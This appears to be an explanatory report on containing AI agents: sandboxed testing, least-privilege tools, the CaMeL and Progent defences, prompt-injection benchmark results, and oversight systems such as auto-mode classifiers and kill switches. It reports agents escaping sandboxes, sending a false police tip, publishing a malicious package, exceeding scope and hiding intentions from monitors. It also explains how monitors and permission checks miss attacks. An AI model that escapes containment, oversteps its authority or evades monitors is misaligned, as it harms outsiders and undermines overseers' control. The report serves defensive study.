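The agent works in a virtual machine on a private network with the three targets. An outside relay connects the agent to the model and stores the key. Software the agent might need is in a read-only folder, and each run starts with fresh copies of everything else. A second sandbox, built with different software, surrounds the exercise. Before the first run, the tester checks every machine for outside connections, lets the model spend several days trying to escape, and has a colleague capture the flag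 from inside.

Two hours into one run, the database crashes. The agent can't reach its flag and begins to look elsewhere.

| Layer | What it would stop | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name that nobody can register | An attack on a real company with the same name | The agent could attack some other outsider if it had a connection |
| Virtual machine | Takeover of the host through a flaw in the agent's own kernel | The virtualisation software could have a flaw |
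| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Scanning the internet or publishing a malicious package | The relay could have a flaw, or the API could offer web search |
| Key held in the relay | Theft of the key | The agent could still send the model unwanted requests |
| Fresh storage and read-only software | Messages and stolen credentials passing between runs | Agents in the same run could still share what they find |
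| Second sandbox | Access to real systems after the first sandbox fails | Both sandboxes could have the same flaw |
| Regular check that the target responds | Hours of searching for another way to finish | The agent could overstep before the next check |

The agent can still wreck the mail server or delete the freight firm's records, but both are invented, and the next run will start with new ones. The tester can therefore let the agent attack freely inside the exercise and see how skilled it is.

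### What a closed test can't show

A closed test may underestimate what a model could do in the real world. A read-only folder of tools can largely replace the downloads that AISI wanted its agents to make, but the information a human attacker could find online is harder to replace. An attacker could look up a newly reported software flaw or study a company's public website, but an agent in a closed test can do this only if the testers have supplied the material.

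Anthropic's practices allow exceptions. If an outside test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This condition is sensible, but protection then depends on a monitor catching each harmful action in time, rather than on a closed connection.

For tasks on the web, testers can save copies of websites and serve them from a machine inside the sandbox. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had been working on a copy of the Philadelphia police page, its false tip would not have reached the police. Copies also stay the same, so testers can compare two models on identical pages several months apart. But a saved page doesn't include the software behind it, so a search box or form won't work unless the testers rebuild that software. A faulty copy is especially risky when the live internet is still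 available, as it was with the government form.

A language model can also invent the websites, as in AISI's simulated supply-chain attack. This lets an agent visit almost any site, but mistakes in the invented pages can make it suspect a test. In Siren, which used imitation internet services, the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, according to Clubic. O'Rahilly and Kaviani don't know whether those models were cautious because of their training or because of that suspicion. An unrealistic test can therefore misrepresent a model's restraint as well as its skill.

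Isolating tests of hacking skill seems worth the loss of realism, because a mistake on the live internet harms people who never agreed to take part. The choice is harder for ordinary web tasks, where the harm has usually been small and the developer needs to test the agent on the live web.

Anthropic has nevertheless cut off internet access for both. Search Engine Journal reports that in October it extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations. It planned to drop some tests and move others offline, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which cites TechCrunch. The restriction will last until Anthropic is confident that it can control and track what its agents do. Anthropic does not appear to have restored access by late November, so the restriction is probably still in place.

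## How can a deployed agent's tools be limited?

A deployed agent has to work on real systems, so a company can't isolate it as fully as an agent being tested. But the company can apply least privilege by limiting what each tool does, what values the agent may supply and how long the agent's access lasts. Suppose a restaurant uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, compares them with the restaurant's orders and pays by bank transfer. It must be able to transfer money, but only to pay genuine invoices.

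### Narrow tools in place of a command line

The restaurant could give the agent a command line on the computer that holds its accounts. This would be quick to set up and would let the agent deal with almost any invoice. But the agent could also delete the accounts or e-mail them to a stranger, and a permission check would have to determine what each piece of code would do before allowing it to run.

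A developer can limit an agent to a few narrow tools, such as one that reads an invoice, one that looks up an order and one that pays a supplier. The payment tool might take only three values: the supplier, the amount and the account number. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, which have a fixed structure that software can check. If no tool deletes accounts, the agent can't delete them, even if it misreads something or follows an instruction planted in the text it reads.

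Narrow tools also rule out some useful work. If a supplier sends a credit note and the agent has no tool for it, a person has to deal with it. A programming agent needs so many different commands that limiting it to a few narrow tools would probably make it useless, so its safety depends more on its sandbox and credentials.

### Access that ends with the task

The payment tool needs a credential for the restaurant's bank account. With a permanent credential, the agent could make a payment at any time, whatever its task. A short-lived one might cover only this week's invoices and expire after an hour. The agent could still make a bad payment during that hour, but not afterward, and any stolen copy of the credential would expire too.

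Microsoft announced permissions of this kind on 19 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* explains that under Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions, an agent starts with no standing access, receives only what its task requires and never gets more than its user has. Microsoft can reduce or revoke that access as the task changes. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that each agent also has its own identity, so a company can distinguish the agent's actions from those of the employee who uses it.

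Microsoft also offers Execution Containers, isolated environments in which company rules govern an agent's access to files, applications and the network. Clubic reports that Microsoft announced their general availability in early October. All of these are Microsoft's own claims about what its products are designed to do, and they don't show how much misuse the products prevent.

### Reading without writing

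The restaurant's agent has to read invoices, orders and the list of suppliers, but has no reason to change them. The restaurant can give it one credential that only allows it to read those records and another that only allows it to make payments. Then, if the agent misreads an invoice, it can't damage the record.

A company can also withdraw read and write access separately. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), when an agent's behaviour starts to look risky, Microsoft's system can block it from writing while still letting it read. The agent could then finish a report but not change anything, which is much less disruptive than shutting it down.

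An agent with read-only access can still leak data through the web addresses it requests. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a permission system that takes this into account. It automatically allows some local reads, but not those that use a value from outside content, such as a link on a web page.

### Limits on spending, and ways to undo a mistake

A spending limit caps the loss even when every other check has failed. If a restaurant's agent can pay at most £2,000 at a time and make at most 15 payments a day, it can't lose more than £30,000 in a day. Most of the restaurant's bills would fit within these limits, but the owner, rather than the agent, would have to make the payment for a new £14,000 oven. Raising the limit per payment to £14,000 would let the agent buy the oven, but it would also increase the possible daily loss to £210,000.

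The payment tool also has to avoid paying the same bill twice. If the bank accepts a transfer but the confirmation never arrives, a persistent agent might well try again. ToolFence gives each approved payment a fixed number of uses, normally one, and reserves a use before it sends the call. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, so the agent can't repeat the payment until someone finds out what happened.

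Developers can make some actions reversible. The payment tool could hold every transfer until five o'clock, which would give the accountant time to cancel one. A database tool could mark a record as inactive instead of deleting it. The restaurant also needs backups of anything the agent can overwrite, stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them. Otherwise, the agent could delete both the database and its backup. A nightly backup restores only last night's records, so the staff would have to re-enter the day's work.

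Other actions can't be undone. The restaurant can't take back a confidential e-mail that a stranger has read, and OpenAI couldn't take back the training method that its agent had published on GitHub. The restaurant needs to limit actions like these more tightly or have a person approve them first.

### The permission check as a rule

A narrow tool and a spending limit still leave one obvious gap, because the agent could pay the right amount to the wrong account. A permission check can cover this if it also considers where each value came from. For a call to tool *t* with values *v*, the rule is:

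> The call may run only if *t* is an allowed tool, *v* satisfies the policy for *t*, and the data behind *v* may be used for that purpose.

The restaurant's policy might allow the agent to use the payment tool only if the amount matches an order, the amount is below £2,000, and the account number comes from the supplier register. Only the accountant can change the register, because if the agent could edit it, a planted instruction could make the agent add a criminal's account and then pay it.

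| Proposed payment | Tool allowed? | Amount within policy? | Account from the register? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £640 to the laundry, using its registered account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| £640 to the laundry, using an account from a criminal's e-mail | Yes | Yes | No | Correctly refused |
| £310 to the fishmonger, using a new account from the fishmonger's own e-mail | Yes | Yes | No | Wrongly refused |

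The check blocks payments to both the fishmonger and the criminal because both account numbers came from an e-mail, and the software can't distinguish the honest sender from the dishonest one. The accountant can phone the fishmonger on a known number and update the register, after which the payment will go through. If the restaurant let the agent accept new bank details by e-mail, the fishmonger would get the money sooner, but the criminal would also be paid. A late payment usually costs much less than a stolen one, so the stricter rule seems better here.

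Li and colleagues tested ToolFence without its value checks, using Llama 3.3 70B on a set of simulated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent, while the share of tasks the agent completed barely changed. A list of permitted tools is therefore not enough when an attacker can misuse a tool that the task needs.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

To apply the third condition, software has to keep track of where every value came from. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, does this by dividing the agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For the restaurant, the steps would be as follows:

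1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no invoices or e-mails. It writes a short program that fetches an invoice, extracts the supplier and amount, looks up the account and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the invoice and returns the supplier and the amount. This model has no access to the payment tool, so a planted sentence can't make it pay anyone.
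4. The interpreter records that both values came from the invoice, and it keeps that record when the program copies or combines them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their origins against the restaurant's policy. It then runs the call or refuses it.

A planted sentence can't add a new step, such as e-mailing the accounts to a stranger, because the planning model never reads it. But it can still affect the data, for example by making the second model report £1,900 instead of £190. The program would pass that figure to the payment tool, and only the policy in the last step could stop the payment, by comparing the amount with the order.

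CaMeL makes some tasks harder because the planning model must write its program before seeing any data. The model needs an exact description of what each tool will return, and it can't easily change its plan if, say, an invoice turns out to be unusual. A request to "do everything on my to-do list" gives it almost nothing to plan with, since all the actions are in the list.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can become part of the instructions it gives another. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so outside text can reach the second agent only as data.

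### How Progent checks a call against a policy

Progent checks an agent's tool calls without changing the agent. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the call's arguments. For example, a rule might allow payments of up to £2,000 to the laundry. Progent applies the rules that forbid a call before those that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

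Writing a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes the first one from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can then propose changes as the agent learns more. For instance, if the invoice turns out to be from the laundry, the model might propose that the payment tool only be allowed to pay the laundry.

The model that proposes policy changes may read planted text, so Progent checks each change with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve the change, unless the company has set a rule that approves or refuses such changes automatically. Only 6 per cent of the changes in Shi and colleagues' main tests needed approval, which should help to limit approval fatigue.

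### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used set of tests for prompt injection. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack accounts, and 35 goals that an attacker might try to make the agent pursue. Researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack.

The simplest defences change only the prompt. One repeats the user's request after each tool result, and another, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The table compares these defences with the permission systems. The Qwen3-max rows come from Li and colleagues, and the GPT-4o rows come from Shi and colleagues.

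| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-max | Repeating the request | 9.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-max | Spotlighting | 11.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-max | CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-max | ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | None | 39.9% | Baseline |
| GPT-4o | Progent | 1.0% | About the same as the baseline |

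The prompt-based defences stopped roughly half the attacks with little or no harm to the agent's work. CaMeL stopped all of them, but the agent also failed at about a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. In a sample of 200 cases, the agent took 81.7 seconds on average with CaMeL, compared with 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 6.3 seconds with no defence. A delay of that length is usually acceptable when processing an invoice, but it might not be when a customer is waiting on the phone.

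Li and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each tested their own system, so results from other researchers are useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Defences that recognise attacks have failed against attackers who adapt to them. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28.0 per cent succeeded after Ma and colleagues adapted the attacks.

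Progent resisted the adapted attacks better, but 7.7 per cent still succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. Its result also depends on who approves policy changes. The 1.0 per cent in the table comes from a test in which every change was approved automatically. With human review, no attacks succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. That assumption seems optimistic, given that most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

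### Whether newer models still need these limits

Most of these results come from older models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer ones on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases on GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. With Multi-CaMeL, no attacks succeeded on any of the five models.

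On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks for groups of agents, giving each agent CaMeL still reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. Better models seem to write better plans, so these losses may continue to shrink.

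In these tests, CaMeL had a downside and no benefit for GPT-5.5. The model may still be unsafe without CaMeL, because the attacks were fixed and it may resist only those particular ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test with adaptive attackers in which every leading model failed at least sometimes. The attacks in *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, are also "relatively weak against the latest frontier models", according to its list of limitations. A company might reasonably accept CaMeL's downside for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that summarises restaurant reviews.

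The user's wording also affects the risk. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list. The rates for more specific requests were 43.3 and 63.9 per cent. Progent and ROPE both kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request, even with adapted attacks. ROPE, a 2026 design by some of the *AutoDojo* researchers, normally accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace that value back to the user.

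### Who writes the policy

Several people usually share this work. At the restaurant, a developer decides which tools exist, the owner sets the spending limit and the accountant maintains the supplier register. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add rules, in order of priority. If the owner's rules forbid payments above £2,000, neither the user nor a model that writes rules for a particular task can override them.

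*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing such rules by hand "error-prone" and notes that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete. A model can write them faster, but it makes mistakes too. In a second set of tests, 3.9 per cent of attacks got past rules a model had written for Progent, mostly because the attacker's tool looked relevant to the task. Rules written by people with more knowledge of the tools stopped all the attacks.

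A policy that nobody can change during a task will also block steps that its writer didn't foresee. When an agent lacks a permission, ToolFence has a separate model check whether the user's request needs it. With the full system, the agent completed 44.3 per cent of its tasks under attack. When Li and colleagues turned this feature off, it completed 35.8 per cent, which was less than the 40.1 per cent completed by an agent with no defence.

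Adding permissions during a long task is risky because an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary, and the reviewing model may then allow too much. In tests of such attacks with Qwen3-max, 29.4 per cent succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3 per cent without a defence. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against ToolFence.

### When an allowed action is harmful

A permission check can approve a harmful action if the harm depends on something the policy doesn't cover. Suppose the laundry invoices the restaurant £640 for tablecloths it never delivered. The restaurant did order them, the amount is correct and the account is in the register, so the agent pays. The owner could require a delivery record, but the kitchen staff would then have to record every delivery, and a forgotten entry would block a legitimate payment.

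The user can also supply the wrong value. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a single task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. This met the policy's requirement that the number come from the user. Checking where a value came from cannot catch this, because the attacker has deceived the person the system trusts.

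Shi and colleagues exclude another kind of harm from Progent's aims, in which an attacker deceives an agent into using a permitted tool in a permitted way. For example, an attacker might persuade an AI travel agent to book one legitimate hotel over another. They left two such cases out of their AgentDojo results, arguing that even a person could not spot the deception if the attacker controlled the information about the hotels. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of permissions, but a customer booked into the worse hotel still loses money.

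According to Help Net Security, Microsoft accepts that least privilege leaves some risk, because an agent with appropriate access could still encounter a malicious instruction in a document. Microsoft's system therefore also assesses an agent's behaviour as it works, which requires software to judge each action in context.

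## What do automatic monitors and stop systems add?

A permission rule compares each call with conditions written in advance. A monitor can also use context, so it might flag that the restaurant's agent is paying the laundry for the ninth time in one morning, even though every payment is within the limits. A live monitor checks a call before it runs and can block it, while an offline monitor reviews the record afterwards.

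### Blocking a call or reading the record

A live monitor, like a person who approves actions, can prevent harm but has only the record of the run so far. It also has to work quickly, because the agent is waiting. An offline monitor checks the whole run, so it would probably find the nine payments that night, but only after the money had gone.

OpenAI's monitoring of its research runs falls between the two. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to TechSpot. That is too slow to stop the first harmful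 call, but it could interrupt an attack that lasts days, like the one on Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's classifier for tests

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a live classifier for its own tests. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because a blocked agent often looks for another way to finish.

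This classifier might have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, in which a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open. It would have been less useful in AISI's test, where the agents were allowed online. A monitor there would have needed to be told which outside systems and actions were off limits. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of the exercise, and to have the monitors track the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout each run.

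Anthropic gave no error rates when it announced this classifier, but it has published some for auto mode, the automatic check that replaces most permission requests in Claude Code.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic doesn't send every call to the auto mode classifier. Claude Code can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the user's project because the user can review those changes later. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go through two stages:

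1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking the call, and leans towards blocking.
2. If the filter flags the call, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

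When auto mode blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision back to the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

Anthropic measured two kinds of error: blocking harmless calls and missing dangerous ones.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
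|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to tool misuse because it comes from agents that really did go too far while trying to help. But it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The sales manager's request to "tidy" the database could cause the same mistake.

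Auto mode has also stopped some serious errors. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to end processes across about two thousand groups of containers, which would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A fixed rule could block that site altogether, but some users have good reasons to publish there.

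Other monitors read the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a harmful plan before any single action looks suspicious. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a model can learn to hide its intentions, so its reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic considers these monitors complementary to ones that check only actions, which can still catch a harmful tool call when the reasoning looks innocent.

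### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are misuse. This rate matches the upper limit Anthropic reported for how often Claude Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions, if each output is one call. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90 per cent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 999,900 calls. It would raise 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 57 would be real.

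In general, if *m* of *N* calls are misuse, and the monitor catches a fraction *c* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then:

> Share of alarms that are real = *mc* / (*mc* + (*N* − *m*)*f*)

The rarer the misuse, the smaller this share becomes, even if the monitor is just as accurate.

| Misuses per million calls | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
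| 100 | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | About 5,000 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | About 4,950 | 65% |

Auto mode's second stage is meant to reduce false alarms, but it also lets more misuses through. At Anthropic's published rates, the fast filter alone would catch about 93 of the 100 misuses and block about 85,000 harmless calls. With both stages, auto mode would catch 83 misuses and block about 4,000 harmless calls.

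Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after an alarm. In auto mode, the agent usually only has to make one more attempt after a false alarm, so a company could tolerate thousands of them. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 5,090 alarms in the first example, it would take about 424 hours, and their attention would probably fade long before the end. Ending the run after every alarm would take less staff time but would spoil many legitimate tests.

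A count of blocked calls is also poor evidence that a monitor works. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of auto mode sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked call, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 calls, all harmless, would still have about a 10 per cent chance of including a blocked call. Gusto would have to check what auto mode blocked to know whether it had prevented any harm.

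### Known cases and new ones

In October, Anthropic said it had developed tools that automatically detect and block the kinds of behaviour in its latest report, such as the false police tip, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Even if the tools blocked every case in that report, this would be weak evidence of how well they would handle new ones, because a developer who has studied a set of cases can keep adjusting a monitor until it catches them all. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic is keeping its internal tests offline until it confirms that its measures "reliably catch behaviors like these".

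OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted OpenAI's security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI already knew what these agents had done when it ran the test, and staff had dismissed an alert during the original incident.

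A fairer test uses cases that the developer hasn't seen. Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past auto mode. Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, and the improvement carried over only partly. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

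Other tests have produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. It never sends some kinds of action to its classifier, but even among the unauthorised actions it does send, it missed 70.3 per cent. These results suggest that a monitor's error rate depends heavily on which cases the tester chooses. The account is second-hand and the test was designed to be difficult, so the figures don't give a rate for ordinary use.

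How much a monitor adds also depends on the model. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested three Claude models on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded with auto mode on, and only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average without it, so the monitor could prevent very few. OpenAI's automatic reviewer made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. Even so, attacks succeeded more often than they did against the Claude models without a monitor.

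### OpenAI's Control Room

An alarm that doesn't block the call helps only if a person or an automatic system then stops the agent. In September, an OpenAI research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A rule that pauses a run when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped, because the reviewer had acknowledged this one.

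On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an identification number.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
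3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if it may.
4. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as stopped. The engine then refuses its further requests.

Nothing the agent writes can get it past this control, because its harness gets no more text from the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the control in the inference engine rather than in each job's own code because researchers run many different jobs and often change the code. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request, so a fault could halt all of OpenAI's research jobs but wouldn't leave a dangerous one running unnoticed.

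*OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, in The Indian Express, reports OpenAI's statement that a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after a stop order. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. An agent that made a tool call every five seconds could make seven more in that time.

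The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem or decide what to do. If the reviewer in September had ordered a stop as soon as they opened the alert, Control Room could have ended the run within about 19 minutes of the breach, but someone still had to decide whether to stop it. A monitor can avoid that delay by sending the order itself, but then a false alarm also halts somebody's research.

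Stopping the model doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The job's own code keeps running, so a command the agent has already sent may still finish. Even after a stop order, somebody would still have had to remove Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from PyPI and replace the stolen Hugging Face credentials.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how many jobs Control Room has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second limit is therefore OpenAI's own figure. Control Room covers only research jobs, and OpenAI uses separate controls to take down the models that customers use.

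### How much traffic the monitors cover

A monitor can't catch misuse in a run it never examines. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The estimate excludes customers' use and models less powerful than GPT-5.5.

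A monitor can still miss misuse in eligible traffic. If it caught 90 per cent of the misuse there, and misuse was equally common elsewhere, it would catch about 68 to 85 per cent of all misuse. The true share could be lower if the unmonitored traffic was riskier. For example, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without the monitors that OpenAI used on many of its training runs.

The estimate is also out of date. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. OpenAI now says it monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with its employees' use of Codex. The researchers also found vulnerabilities in the system. OpenAI says it has patched all those that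 affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the patches.

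## Which kinds of safeguard work best?

Nobody seems to have compared training, written rules, human checks and engineering safeguards on the same agents doing the same work. Workplace safety researchers have spent decades studying a similar choice, between fitting a guard to a machine and teaching people to keep their hands away from it, and their findings mostly favour the guard. The incidents of 2026 allow a second, much rougher comparison.

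### The hierarchy of controls

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sorts safety measures into five levels and advises employers to start at the top. According to NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the top three levels are more effective because they control a hazard without much human action. Gloves, which are in the bottom level, protect workers only if they wear them correctly every time. The last column of the table below gives the closest equivalent for an agent.

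| Level | Workplace example | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stopping the use of a toxic chemical | No connection to the live database |
| Substitution | Plant-based ink in place of solvent-based ink | A copy of the database, or a saved copy of a website |
| Engineering controls | Barriers and ventilation | Permission checks, narrow credentials, network limits and monitors |
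| Administrative controls | Training, job rotation and limits on who enters an area | Scope statements, staff procedures and approval of actions |
| Protective equipment | Gloves | The defences of whoever the agent might harm |

Workers wear protective equipment because they are at risk. With agents, the people at risk are often outsiders, and their own defences sometimes limited the harm in 2026. A spam filter kept the false murder tip from reaching Philadelphia's investigators. Anthropic reports that PyPI's security systems automatically removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, though 15 systems had already installed it. NIOSH tells employers not to rely on protective equipment alone when other effective controls are available. A laboratory has even less excuse for relying on outsiders' defences, because outsiders don't know that a test is under way.

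Training the model is harder to place. NIOSH counts training as an administrative control because it teaches workers to handle a hazard that remains. But an agent is both the worker and the source of the hazard. Training it not to delete live records reduces the hazard itself, which is closer to substitution. Training the model could belong in second place or fourth, and evidence about training people doesn't show which.

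NIOSH also warns that a substitute can bring new risks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it tended to exceed its scope. A newer model is a safer substitute only if it behaves better than the model it replaces.

### How well the ranking holds in workplaces

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies, published up to July 2015, of 120 safety measures. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared a group before and after a change with a group that had no change, and 54 followed accident figures over time. The table gives the main findings. Dyreborg and colleagues call evidence strong when at least three high-quality studies agree.

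| Measure | Follow-up | Effect on accidents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Up to 1 year | Moderate | Strong |
| Engineering controls | 1 to 3 years | Moderate | Strong |
| Engineering controls | Over 3 years | Little | Limited |
| Safety training | Up to 1 year | None | Limited |
| Safety training | 1 to 3 years | Moderate | Limited |
| Individual feedback or coaching | Up to 1 year | None to little | Moderate |
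| Enforcement of safety laws | Over 3 years | Little | Strong |
| Administrative controls | Up to 3 years | Unknown | Insufficient |
| Measures for individuals and organisations combined | Over 3 years | Strong | Moderate |

Engineering controls have the best record, but the size of their effect is uncertain. In controlled before-and-after studies with up to a year of follow-up, the odds of injury were 72 per cent lower with engineering controls. Randomised evidence for the same period showed a reduction of only 28 per cent, with a margin of error wide enough to include no benefit. The long-term result was weak, but this may be because none of the five studies behind it was of high quality, rather than because the controls became less effective over time.

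Engineering controls worked best when they did not depend on workers choosing to use them. Hospitals, for example, greatly reduced needle injuries with redesigned equipment that removed the risk. The same is probably true for agents. A database account without delete permission blocks deletions in every session, while a Claude Code user can turn off permission requests.

Administrative controls rank low, but few researchers have tested them well, and nobody has shown that they fail. Dyreborg and colleagues found only two studies of them, one on crime in liquor stores and one on needle precautions among nurses, and could not estimate an effect from either.

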